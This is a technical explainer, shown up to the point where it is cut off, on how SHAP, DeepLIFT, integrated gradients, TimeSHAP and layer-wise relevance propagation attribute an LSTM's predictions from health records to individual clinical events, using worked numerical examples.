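# How SHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation and attention weights explain sequence models of health records

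## How does a recurrent model read a patient's record, and what would explain its prediction?

Hospitals and insurers keep dated records of each patient's diagnoses, procedures, drugs and test results. A recurrent neural network can process these entries one at a time and output the probability of a later outcome, such as death, readmission to hospital or an infection. Because the probability alone doesn't show which entries drove it, researchers commonly use three kinds of score to find out: SHAP values, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and attention weights. Each method gives every entry a number, but the three calculate their numbers in very different ways and can disagree about the same patient.

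### The record as a sequence of events

An event is one coded entry in the record. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe each event by its variable (such as blood glucose), measured value and timestamp. Many models keep only the code and drop the value. This suits long outpatient histories better than intensive care, where the size of a measurement matters a great deal.

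The values available to a model depend on where the record comes from. Insurance claims list what was billed by every provider the patient visited. Hospital records include laboratory results and vital signs, but usually from only one hospital system. Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of electronic health record data*, linked the two sources for older patients with type 2 diabetes in Florida, about 12,900 of them in an average year. The claims contained no body mass index and no results for HbA1c, the standard blood test for diabetes control. The hospital system's records contained only 38% of the encounters that appeared in the claims, and 68% of the deaths. An event missing from a hospital record may well have happened elsewhere, and no explanation method can assign relevance to an event that wasn't in the model's input.

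The spacing of events is irregular too. Primary-care histories can run for decades with long gaps, while an intensive-care stay produces entries every few minutes. One approach is to convert the data to regular time steps. Lipton, Elkan and colleagues did this in *Learning to Diagnose with LSTM Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), using 13 measurements from 10,401 stays in a children's intensive care unit. They averaged each measurement by the hour and gave the network filled-in values where nothing had been measured. They filled gaps from neighbouring hours, but if a whole series was missing, they used a clinically normal value, reasoning that clinicians often skip a test they expect to be normal.

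The other way is to treat the record like a sentence, with events as words. Cheong, Meharizghi and colleagues did this in *Explainability of Traditional and Deep Learning Models on Longitudinal Healthcare Records* (2022), using US Medicare claims from 2009 to 2012. They turned each diagnosis or procedure code into a token, one item from a fixed vocabulary of about 1,000. Stretches without care also became tokens, which gave the number of days until the next event. They ordered events by date and put those that shared a date in random order.

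Both choices affect any explanation. A gap token can receive a score just as a diagnosis can, so "eleven days without care" may appear as a reason for a prediction. And if a score depends on which of two same-day events came first, it depends on an order that was chosen at random.

Measured values, such as lab results, can be turned into tokens in more than one way. In *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) divided each variable's values into ten bins of equal frequency and compared two encodings. A joint encoding makes one token of the test and its bin ("glucose, third bin"). A factorised encoding uses separate tokens for the test and the bin, so the network must learn that the same bin token means something different after glucose than after creatinine. They used a transformer, a network that relates events to one another through attention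 instead of reading them in order. The joint encoding gave better predictions on 73 of 74 tasks, but the average gain in AUC was small, at 0.008. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not; guessing gives 0.5. The joint encoding is also more convenient for explanation, because a single score covers the whole measurement.

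In the same experiment, giving the network the patient's age in days at each event raised the AUC by only 0.003 over using the order of events alone, and separate time-interval tokens performed slightly worse than order alone. *TWICE* (2026), a model of intensive-care stays, still uses such tokens. It inserts one between consecutive events at least a minute apart, choosing from seven interval lengths. Its training records contain roughly 10,000 tokens per hospital encounter, so an explanation of one patient's prediction might contain thousands of scores.

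### From codes to a risk

A network computes with numbers, so each token must be converted to them. The simplest form is a one-hot vector, which has one position per code in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token's code and 0 everywhere else. These vectors are long, and any two codes are equally far apart. *Representation Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Weng and Szolovits, 2019) explains the usual remedy, which is to give each code an embedding, a short list of learned numbers. Similar codes tend to have similar embeddings. If $e_t$ is the one-hot vector of the event at step $t$ and $E$ is the table of embeddings, the network's input is $x_t = E e_t$. Cheong and colleagues used embeddings of eight numbers for artificial records with 45 different codes. None of the eight numbers has a clinical meaning on its own, so a method that scores individual numbers has to add up the eight scores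 to score the event.

The recurrent network in most of this work is the LSTM (long short-term memory network). At each step it updates two lists of numbers: a cell state $s_t$, which serves as its memory, and a hidden state $h_t$, which it passes on to the next step and to the output. In the version that Lipton and colleagues used, written here for a single layer, the update is

$$
\begin{aligned}
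g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
s_t &= i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot s_{t-1}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(s_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the offsets $b$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

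The candidate $g_t$ is the new content that the current event could add to the memory. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of that content is added, and the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory is kept. If the forget gate stays at 0.9, about 35% of an entry is left after ten more events. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory passes into the hidden state. After the last event, at step $T$, an output layer turns the hidden state into a risk, $\hat{y} = \sigma(w^\top h_T + b)$.

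The forget gate was a later addition. In the original design, as *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) explains, the memory fed back into itself with a fixed weight of one, so old content never faded. In *LSTM*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) ran 5,400 training experiments on speech, handwriting and music with eight variants of the network. None clearly beat the standard design, and removing the forget gate or the final $\tanh$ hurt performance most.

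LSTMs are no longer the default for health records. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) identify three dominant families of models: recurrent models, attention-based models such as transformers, and hybrids of the two.

### A record of three events

A very short record makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose a patient has a myocardial infarction (a heart attack), then an eye examination, then pneumonia. The model gives a risk of readmission of 0.8. With none of the three events known, it gives a reference risk of 0.2. An explanation has to account for the difference of 0.6. (Some methods work on the log-odds, the score before the final $\sigma$. There the two risks are +1.39 and −1.39, and the difference is 2.77.)

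Here is how one cell of the memory might change as the LSTM processes this record. The numbers are invented.

| Step | Event | Input gate $i$ | Candidate $g$ | Forget gate $f$ | Cell state $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Myocardial infarction | 0.9 | 0.9 | – | 0.81 |
| 2 | Eye examination | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 3 | Pneumonia | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.27 |

The infarction writes a large value. The eye examination adds almost nothing and erases very little. Pneumonia adds 0.56 to what remains. Since every step only scales the old memory and adds to it, the final state splits exactly into one term per event:

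$$
s_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k\Big) \odot i_t \odot g_t
$$

For this cell the terms are 0.69 for the infarction, 0.02 for the eye examination and 0.56 for pneumonia.

Those three numbers are an incomplete explanation because the gates and the candidate at step 3 depend on $h_2$, which carries the memory of the infarction. Without the infarction, the input gate at the pneumonia step might have been 0.3 instead of 0.7, and pneumonia would have added less than half as much to the cell. Some of pneumonia's 0.56 is therefore due to the infarction, or to the two events together, and the equations don't determine how to divide it. A real network also has many such cells, which the output layer combines. Any attribution method for an LSTM has to divide these joint effects in some way.

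### The same record as counts

Much of the literature compares the LSTM with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted decision trees introduced in *XGBoost* (2016). Boosting adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to reduce the error left by the earlier ones. The trees need an input of fixed length, so Cheong and colleagues gave XGBoost one column per code, holding the number of times the code occurred in the record. The example record becomes a 1 each for infarction, eye examination and pneumonia, and a 0 for every other code. A second patient with pneumonia first and the infarction last would have the same counts, so XGBoost must output the same risk for both patients, whereas the LSTM can output different risks.

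XGBoost has a column for every code, with a zero for each code missing from the patient's record, so an explanation can attribute a prediction to the absence of an event ("no diuretics, hence higher risk"). The LSTM receives only the events that occurred, so its attributions cover only those. Scoring each method by how many important events it finds is therefore not quite the same test for the two models.

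Ignoring the order of events often reduces accuracy surprisingly little, and models that use only counts sometimes do better. *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model* (2026) uses boosted trees on code counts plus age and sex as its "strong tabular baseline". In *Cross-Representation Benchmarking in Time-Series Electronic Health Records for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025), a pretrained sequence model did best when there were few labelled examples, but count-based models overtook it when all the training data were used. In *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction*, Aslam, Chapman and colleagues (2026) trained models on 570,125 elderly patients in UK primary care. Their temporal graph network, which takes the time between events as an input, reached an AUC of 0.702 on the test patients, while a penalised logistic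 regression reached 0.733. Neither of these sequence models was an LSTM, so the results don't transfer directly to LSTMs, but they do give reason to doubt that a model must be gaining from order just because it can use it.

### What an explanation would be

The usual explanation is an attribution, a score for how much an input contributed to a model's prediction. *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2021) defines an attribution method as one that takes an input $x = [x_1, \dots, x_N]$ and one chosen output $S_c(x)$, and returns a list $R^c = [R^c_1, \dots, R^c_N]$, where $R^c_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to that output. Some methods can give a negative score to an event that lowered the predicted risk. The list for the example record has three entries.

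Such a list is a per-patient, or local, explanation of one prediction, which is what a doctor at the bedside needs. Someone checking whether a model has picked up a billing artefact probably wants a global explanation, which ranks events by importance over a whole population. Researchers usually build it by averaging the absolute values of each event's per-patient scores. Both kinds of explanation score each input separately. Yeo and colleagues object that such scores cannot express a pattern that spans several measurements and hours, such as "kidney function worsening over two days".

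Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two often-confused standards for judging an attribution. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model uses, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. For health records, plausibility means how well the explanation agrees with clinical knowledge.

The example record shows how much a faithful explanation can differ from a plausible one. Suppose the model relies heavily on the eye examination because that code marked patients with long-standing diabetes in its training data. An explanation that puts the eye examination first is then faithful, but a cardiologist may well dismiss it. If the explanation names the infarction and the pneumonia instead, it looks right to the cardiologist but is wrong about the model. This second explanation is more dangerous because it hides the shortcut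 that an audit should find.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness. If people could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model's workings, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Expert-written lists of correct answers are also unsuitable, because they record what the model ought to use rather than what it does use. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be perfectly faithful, and they ask for faithfulness to be measured by degree rather than as a yes or no.

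### Why accuracy does not settle it

Training only compares the predicted risk with the outcome, so a network can rely on any set of events that predicts the outcome equally well. Health records contain many such interchangeable events. An infarction, for example, leads to a catheterisation, new drugs and follow-up visits, each with its own code. One network might rely on the diagnosis and another on the prescriptions, and their AUCs could be identical. In practice, Cheong and colleagues found that a well-sized LSTM and one that was too large predicted about equally well, but the larger one's attributions matched the known drivers much less closely.

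We therefore need something other than accuracy to show which events the model used. The three candidates, SHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and attention weights, measure different things. A SHAP value is the average change in the prediction when an event is added, taken over all the orders in which the events could be added. LRP passes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, and divides it among the events. Each event's share is called its relevance. An attention weight is a non-negative number that the network computes for each step. The weights sum to one over the sequence, and each one sets how much that step's hidden state contributes to the network's summary of the record.

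These explanations are hard to check on real patients because a record shows that a patient went back to hospital but not why. Clinicians who review the same case may disagree about the cause, and, as Cheong and colleagues note, a known risk factor may have played no role in a particular patient's case. Even knowing the true cause would not show whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because the model may have predicted the right risk from the wrong events.

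## How does SHAP divide a prediction among clinical events?

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, compares a patient's predicted risk with a reference risk and divides the difference among the events in the record. Lloyd Shapley published the rule for this division in 1953 as a way to share a joint payoff among players, and several researchers later applied it to predictions by treating the inputs as the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017) named SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and showed that six existing explanation methods share one mathematical form.

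### Averaging over orders

The example record contains an infarction, an eye examination and pneumonia. Suppose the model gives a risk of 0.2 with no events, 0.5 with the infarction alone, 0.3 with pneumonia alone and 0.8 with both. The eye examination never changes the risk.

Now add the events one at a time and credit each with the change it causes. The infarction raises the risk by 0.3 if it comes first, but by 0.5 if pneumonia is already there. Its credit depends on the order of adding, so Shapley's rule averages over all the orders. (This order has nothing to do with dates. Each event keeps its own place in the sequence however late it enters the calculation.)

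| Order of adding | Infarction | Eye examination | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infarction, eye, pneumonia | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Infarction, pneumonia, eye | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Eye, infarction, pneumonia | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Eye, pneumonia, infarction | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Pneumonia, infarction, eye | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Pneumonia, eye, infarction | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |

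The three values add up to 0.6, which is the whole difference between 0.2 and 0.8. In general, for a set $F$ of $n$ events, the value of event $i$ is

$$
\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]
$$

Here $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the events in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the events in $S$ come before $i$. For the infarction, the sum is $\tfrac13(0.3)+\tfrac16(0.3)+\tfrac16(0.5)+\tfrac13(0.5)=0.4$.

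A shorter calculation gives the same numbers. The infarction alone adds 0.3 and pneumonia alone adds 0.1, but together they add 0.6. SHAP splits the extra 0.2 equally between them, which is a convention, so the infarction gets 0.4 and pneumonia gets 0.2. These values don't show that the extra 0.2 came from the combination. A model that always added 0.4 for an infarction and 0.2 for pneumonia, with no joint effect, would have exactly the same explanation for this patient.

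### Why this average and not another

Lundberg and Lee ask three things of an explanation that gives each input one number and adds the numbers up:

- Local accuracy: the reference output plus all the values equals the model's output.
- Missingness: an input that is absent from the record gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that an event's effect grows or stays the same whatever else is present, the event's value doesn't fall.

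Only the Shapley values meet all three conditions. The proof builds on a 1985 result by the economist H. Peyton Young.

This theorem guarantees a unique set of SHAP values only for a given $v$, and it doesn't fix what the model's output "without pneumonia" should be. Two analysts who remove events in different ways can therefore get different SHAP values.

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit the way SHAP does. They described a sickness score that is 5 when a patient has either a fever or a cough, 2 when the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both symptoms, the symptom added first contributes 5 and the other takes away 3, so averaging over the two orders gives each a SHAP value of 1. The participants' answers agreed with SHAP much better than with two rival methods. This is some evidence that people find the division natural when they can see the whole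 formula, but only 30 people judged this score, and the result has little bearing on an LSTM, whose computation people can't follow in the same way.

### What does it mean to remove an event?

An LSTM has no built-in way to treat an event such as pneumonia as unknown. To compute $v(S)$, an analyst therefore has to feed the network a record in which the events outside $S$ are missing, and there are several ways to construct one.

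The most literal way to remove an event is to delete it, so that later events move up and the network receives a shorter sequence. An LSTM accepts sequences of any length, but deletion can garble the timing. If the record contains tokens for gaps in care, deleting a visit between two gaps leaves both gap tokens side by side. It's also not obvious what deleting a gap token would mean, since the days still passed.

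Padding replaces the event with the filler token that software uses to bring short records up to a common length. If the software skips filler tokens, padding amounts to deleting the event; otherwise, the network processes the filler as an event.

A neutral embedding keeps the step but replaces its input with a vector of zeros. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suggest this for text. In an LSTM, a zero input can still change the memory, because setting $x_t = 0$ in the forget gate leaves $\sigma(U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$, which can erase part of it. The network's response to the zero vector is also somewhat arbitrary unless training included that vector.

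The usual choice in SHAP is a background set. The software fills the removed positions with entries from other patients' records, runs the model on each mixture and averages:

$$
v(S) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} f\big(x_S,\, x^{(b)}_{\bar S}\big)
$$

Here $x_S$ is the part of the patient's record that stays, and $x^{(b)}_{\bar S}$ is what background record $b$ has in the other positions. Cheong and colleagues used 300 training records as the background set. With every event removed, the formula gives the reference risk, which is the average prediction over the background set.

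The choice of background can reverse the ranking of two events. Suppose the background contains only cardiac patients who all have an infarction in the same position and no pneumonia. Replacing this patient's infarction now puts in another infarction, so its value drops from 0.4 to 0. The reference risk becomes 0.5, and pneumonia's value rises from 0.2 to 0.3, although the model and the patient haven't changed. The first explanation shows why this patient is at higher risk than patients in general, and the second shows why the risk is higher than for others on the cardiac ward. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, recommend starting from the question "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

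SHAP scores depend on which patients serve as the reference. *ISeeU* (2019) used a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the time axis, to predict death from 22 variables in 22,413 intensive-care patients. The reference was the average patient. For one 20-year-old with a predicted risk of 0.58, age received a large negative score. It would have scored close to zero if the reference had been other 20-year-olds. The network also received fixed facts, such as age and type of admission, at every hour, and the same fact got different scores at different hours, sometimes with opposite signs.

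Another problem with background sets is that the mixtures may be records that no patient would have. A discharge can appear without an admission, or a man's record can include a childbirth. Sundararajan and colleagues warned that some combinations may be very unlike anything in the training data, and speculated that this could distort the attributions. I think this is a serious concern for health records because the codes depend so heavily on each other. The network still produces an output for an impossible record, but nothing in its training ensures that the output is sensible.

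Lundberg and Lee's definition avoids this in principle by averaging the prediction over patients who share the events in $S$, so the filled-in events would have to be ones that plausibly occur with those that are kept. That average is hard to estimate, so in practice most software assumes that the inputs are independent and draws the replacements without regard to the events in $S$. *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, estimates the conditional version and also covers time-series forecasts. But conditioning can give credit to a code that the model ignores, because that code is correlated with one that the model uses.

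### KernelSHAP: estimating the values by regression

The exact formula needs the model's output for every subset of events. Three events have 8 subsets, and 30 events have more than a billion. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits a linear formula to the results:

$$
g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i z_i
$$

Each $z_i$ is 1 if event $i$ is present and 0 if not. The fitted coefficients are the estimated SHAP values, provided that the regression weights each subset by

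$$
\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}
$$

where $|z|$ is the number of events present. For the empty and the full record the weight is infinite, which forces the formula to match the model exactly at both ends.

The example can be solved by hand. The eye examination has no effect, so it can be left out. The empty and full subsets require $\phi_0 = 0.2$ and $\phi_I + \phi_P = 0.6$. The other two subsets, the infarction alone and pneumonia alone, have equal weights. The regression therefore minimises $(0.3-\phi_I)^2 + (0.1-\phi_P)^2$, which gives $\phi_I = 0.4$ and $\phi_P = 0.2$, as before.

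In a longer record, the weights are largest for subsets that are nearly empty or nearly full. With 30 events, a subset of one event has a weight of 1/30, and a subset of 15 has a weight below one billionth. The 155 million subsets of 15 together have only about an eighth of the total weight of the 30 single-event subsets. LIME, an older method, fits the same kind of linear formula, but its designers chose the weights by judgement, so it generally doesn't recover the Shapley values.

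KernelSHAP uses only the model's outputs, so it works on an LSTM without special handling of the gates. Its weakness is that it has to run the model many times. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on decision trees, it needed fewer runs than sampling feature orders directly, but Fan and colleagues still judged it too slow for explaining a whole hospital population.

### DeepLIFT and integrated gradients

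A neural network's internal calculations can be used to divide a prediction faster. The obvious way is to use the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when an input changes very slightly, but this fails when the network is saturated. Suppose either of two diagnoses is enough to push a unit to its maximum, and the patient has both. A slight change in either leaves the unit's output the same, so both gradients are zero, even though the two diagnoses account for all of that output.

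DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, compares whole activations instead of slight changes. It runs the network on the patient's record and on a reference record, and notes the difference $\Delta$ at every neuron. It then works backwards from the output with multipliers, each defined as a contribution divided by the difference that caused it:

$$
m(x, t) = \frac{C(x, t)}{\Delta x}, \qquad
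m(x, z) = \sum_{k} m(x, h_k)\, m(h_k, z)
$$

Here $C(x,t)$ is the contribution of neuron $x$ to neuron $t$, and the second formula adds up the routes from $x$ to $z$ through the neurons $h_k$. The multiplier is the weight for a weighted sum and, under the Rescale rule, $\Delta y / \Delta x$ for a function of one input, such as $\tanh$. The contributions are meant to add up to the difference in output. In the saturated unit, each diagnosis gets half of that difference.

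The Rescale rule can still mislead. For example, if a network computes the smaller of two inputs, measured from a reference of zero, the rule assigns all the credit to the smaller input, although both matter. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added a RevealCancel rule, which treats positive and negative influences separately and averages their effects over the two orders in which they can be added. This rule gives each input half the credit in the example. They also advise explaining the log-odds rather than the probability, because a probability cannot rise above 1. A strong event that contributes 0.5 to the probability by itself contributes only 0.25 when an equally strong event is also present.

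Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with saturation by moving gradually from a baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$ and adding up the gradients on the way:

$$
\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha
$$

These attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. In practice, the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations, regardless of the number of inputs. For a health record, the path runs between embeddings, so most points on it don't correspond to any clinical code.

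Integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ sharply. If a function returns the smaller of its two inputs, and those inputs are 1 and 3 with baselines of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

The stronger objection to DeepLIFT is that it can give different attributions for two networks with identical outputs for every possible input, because its scores depend on how the network carries out the calculation. Integrated gradients depends only on the function the network computes.

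### Why gates trouble DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT's basic rules cover weighted sums and functions of one input. An LSTM also multiplies two changing quantities, a gate and the content that it lets through. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, found that DeepLIFT failed to produce meaningful results on such networks. They illustrated the problem with the function

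$$
h(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)
$$

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. At $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, the output is 1, and at a baseline of zero it is 0. DeepLIFT, in the form they analysed, gives each input a score of 1, for a total of 2. Integrated gradients gives 0.75 and 0.25, which add up correctly.

The same thing happens in the example record. At the pneumonia step, the input gate was 0.7 and the candidate was 0.8, so the cell gained 0.56. Suppose their reference values are 0.5 and 0, so the reference product is 0. The whole 0.56 must then be divided between the gate and the candidate, which can be done in at least three ways.

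| Treatment of the product | Gate | Candidate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient rule for products | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Equal split of the joint change | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Gate treated as a fixed weight | 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

When two factors are multiplied, the ordinary rule counts their joint change twice. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) described an early version of DeepLIFT that already split this change equally between the factors, which gives their Shapley values. The 2017 paper still listed the use of DeepLIFT on recurrent networks as an open question. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) treated the gates as weights instead of splitting the change.

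Whether the gate receives credit or counts as a fixed weight affects the patient's explanation, because the gate at the pneumonia step depends on the memory of the infarction. Credit given to the gate can pass back to the infarction. If the gate counts as a fixed weight, no credit passes back through it, and pneumonia keeps credit that a SHAP calculation on whole records would partly give to the infarction. Adding up the scores won't reveal this, since the total is correct either way.

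### DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP

DeepLIFT and integrated gradients start from a single reference, and *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) found that their results depend heavily on it. Averaging over many references makes any one less likely to dominate and brings the scores closer to SHAP values, which also average over a background set. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains that DeepSHAP extends DeepLIFT in this way and that expected gradients does the same for integrated gradients.

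DeepSHAP calculates SHAP values for small components of the network, where the calculation is easy, and chains them together with DeepLIFT's multipliers. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that chaining is exact only if the inputs are independent and the network is linear. An LSTM is not linear. The *General Taylor Framework* paper describes DeepLIFT's Rescale rule as integrated gradients applied layer by layer, and says the two give similar results when there are few layers. An LSTM applies the same step once for every event, so a record of several hundred events makes it, in effect, several hundred layers deep.

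GradientSHAP is another name for expected gradients. It estimates

$$
\phi_i \approx \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]
$$

by drawing a background record $x'$ and a random point $\alpha$ on the path, calculating one gradient there, and repeating. The version in Captum, a library of attribution methods, also adds random noise to the input. Its documentation lists the same two assumptions, independent inputs and a linear explanation. GradientSHAP handles gates correctly in the sense that its scores add up, apart from sampling error. What it estimates, however, is an average of integrated gradients, and as the example of the smaller of two numbers shows, that can differ from the Shapley value however many samples the analyst draws.

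### TimeSHAP: scores for events, features and cells

KernelSHAP was designed for models with one fixed list of inputs. If it is applied carelessly to a recurrent network, it explains only the latest event and treats the hidden state, which carries the network's information about earlier events, as fixed. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) note in *TimeSHAP* that an earlier analysis of intensive-care mortality did this. Treating the hidden state as one extra input is a little better, but it gives all the earlier events a single combined score. TimeSHAP instead makes changes throughout the sequence and recomputes the hidden state each time.

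It arranges the record as a table with one column per event and one row per feature, such as heart rate or drug dose. A background table holds each feature's average in the training data. The method then produces three kinds of score:

- For an event score, it replaces whole columns with background values.
- For a feature score, it replaces whole rows, which removes that feature from every event.
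- For a cell score, it replaces single entries, such as the heart rate at one particular event.

Apart from this replacement step, the calculation is the same as in KernelSHAP. The average is harder to define for records made of codes, because codes such as those for pneumonia and an eye examination can't be averaged directly. An analyst could average their embeddings, but the result would not match any code.

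Long sequences have too many subsets to sample well, so TimeSHAP first prunes old events:

1. Split the sequence just before the latest event, into an older part and a recent part.
2. Treat the two parts as two players and compute their exact Shapley values, which takes four subsets.
3. If the older part's value is smaller in size than a threshold $\eta$, merge all its events into one player and stop.
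4. Otherwise, move the split one event further back and repeat.

In the example record, nothing gets merged because the older part always contains the infarction and has a value of 0.4. A record with ten uneventful years before the infarction would shrink to four players.

Scoring cells requires further grouping. TimeSHAP picks out the events and features with large scores and gives separate scores only to the cells where they cross. The remaining cells of each important event form one group, as do the remaining cells of each important feature. The pruned events form another group, and everything left over forms the last. Two important events and three important features give 13 groups, compared with 600 cells in the table Bento and colleagues use as an illustration.

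They tested the method on a bank fraud model that used a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which is similar to an LSTM but simpler. The data contained about 20 million logins, transactions and changes to account settings. They measured how pruning changed the event scores for 1,000 sequences that the model had flagged as fraud, using up to 32,000 sampled subsets per sequence. To measure how much the scores varied between runs, they ran each explanation ten times and divided the standard deviation of the scores by their mean.

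| Threshold $\eta$ | Median length after pruning | Sequences short enough for exact values | Relative standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 138.5 | 10.0% | 1.71 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 36.5% | 1.09 |
| 0.025 | 14 | 58.3% | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 78.8% | 0.68 |

They chose 0.025. Even at that value, the scores varied between runs by nearly as much as their average, so a single run is weak evidence about any one event in a long sequence.

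The latest event accounted for 41% of the score on average. In one sequence of 286 events with a fraud score of 0.84, pruning merged the oldest 277. The largest contribution, 0.48, came from a change to the account settings four events before the end, and the final transaction contributed only 0.001. Fraud analysts recognised the pattern of a settings change, a login and a transfer, which is evidence that the explanation is plausible. The feature scores also put unusual weight on the client's age, and a later audit found that the model wrongly flagged older clients more often. That audit is the most convincing part of the evaluation, because it checked a suspicion raised by the explanations against the model's errors.

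It is less clear whether pruning suits health records. Bento and colleagues justify it by saying that old events rarely matter, which is reasonable when detecting a stolen bank account but less so for a patient whose cancer treatment ended eight years ago. The threshold also applies to the combined contribution of the older events. If an old diagnosis raises the risk by 0.1 and an old operation lowers it by 0.1, the total is close to zero, and pruning can hide both.

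### What the calculation costs

Computing exact SHAP values requires running the model on every subset of the inputs with every background record. *SHAP Computation*, a set of course notes, gives the number of runs as $N B\, 2^{D}$ for explaining $N$ cases with $D$ inputs and $B$ background records. One patient with 30 events and 300 background records would require about 320 billion runs, or ten years at a millisecond each. Each run also takes longer as the record grows, because an LSTM processes events one at a time.

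KernelSHAP with 32,000 subsets and the same 300 background records needs 9.6 million runs, which take a little under three hours. TimeSHAP needs only 32,000 runs because it uses one average background instead of 300 records. DeepSHAP needs roughly one forward and one backward pass per background record, however many events there are. According to the SHAP library's documentation, 100 background records give a good estimate and 1,000 give a very good one. The error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of background records, so using 1,000 instead of 100 takes ten times as much computation and cuts the error to about a third.

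Recent methods compute exact SHAP values much faster, but not for LSTMs. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) explains that exact calculation is generally feasible only when a model has a structure that an algorithm can exploit, and lists decision trees, linear models, Gaussian processes and several others, but not LSTMs. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) covers models built from products with one factor per input, and computes all the values for $d$ inputs and $n$ training examples in time proportional to $d^2 n$. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) handles such products and decision trees to an accuracy that the user sets in advance. An LSTM also multiplies terms together, but each of its gates depends on all the earlier events, so its output doesn't break down into one factor per event. Much of the literature therefore compares XGBoost and LSTMs on unequal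 terms, because XGBoost's SHAP values can be computed exactly from its trees, while an LSTM's SHAP values for a long record are estimates.

For time series, the practical gains have come from computing fewer scores. *ShaTS* (2025), developed for detecting faults and attacks in industrial sensor networks, assigns Shapley values to groups of inputs chosen beforehand. It computes the values exactly when there are few groups, and samples subsets of each size separately when there are many. A hospital could group events by visit in the same way. Exact values for a patient with 300 events over 12 visits would then require only 4,096 subsets, but the scores would show which visits mattered, not which diagnoses made during them.

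## How does layer-wise relevance propagation trace a prediction back through an LSTM?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output score as the total relevance and divides it among the neurons of each layer in turn, working backwards from the output to the input. This takes one forward pass and one backward pass, however many events the record contains. LRP removes no events, so it needs no background set. Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 for image classifiers. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) extended it to LSTMs by adding a rule for the gates.

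### Dividing relevance at one neuron

Most of a network consists of weighted sums. Neuron $j$ adds up its inputs $z_i$, each multiplied by a weight, and a bias: $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$. If the neuron has relevance $R_j$, the epsilon rule passes to each input the amount

$$
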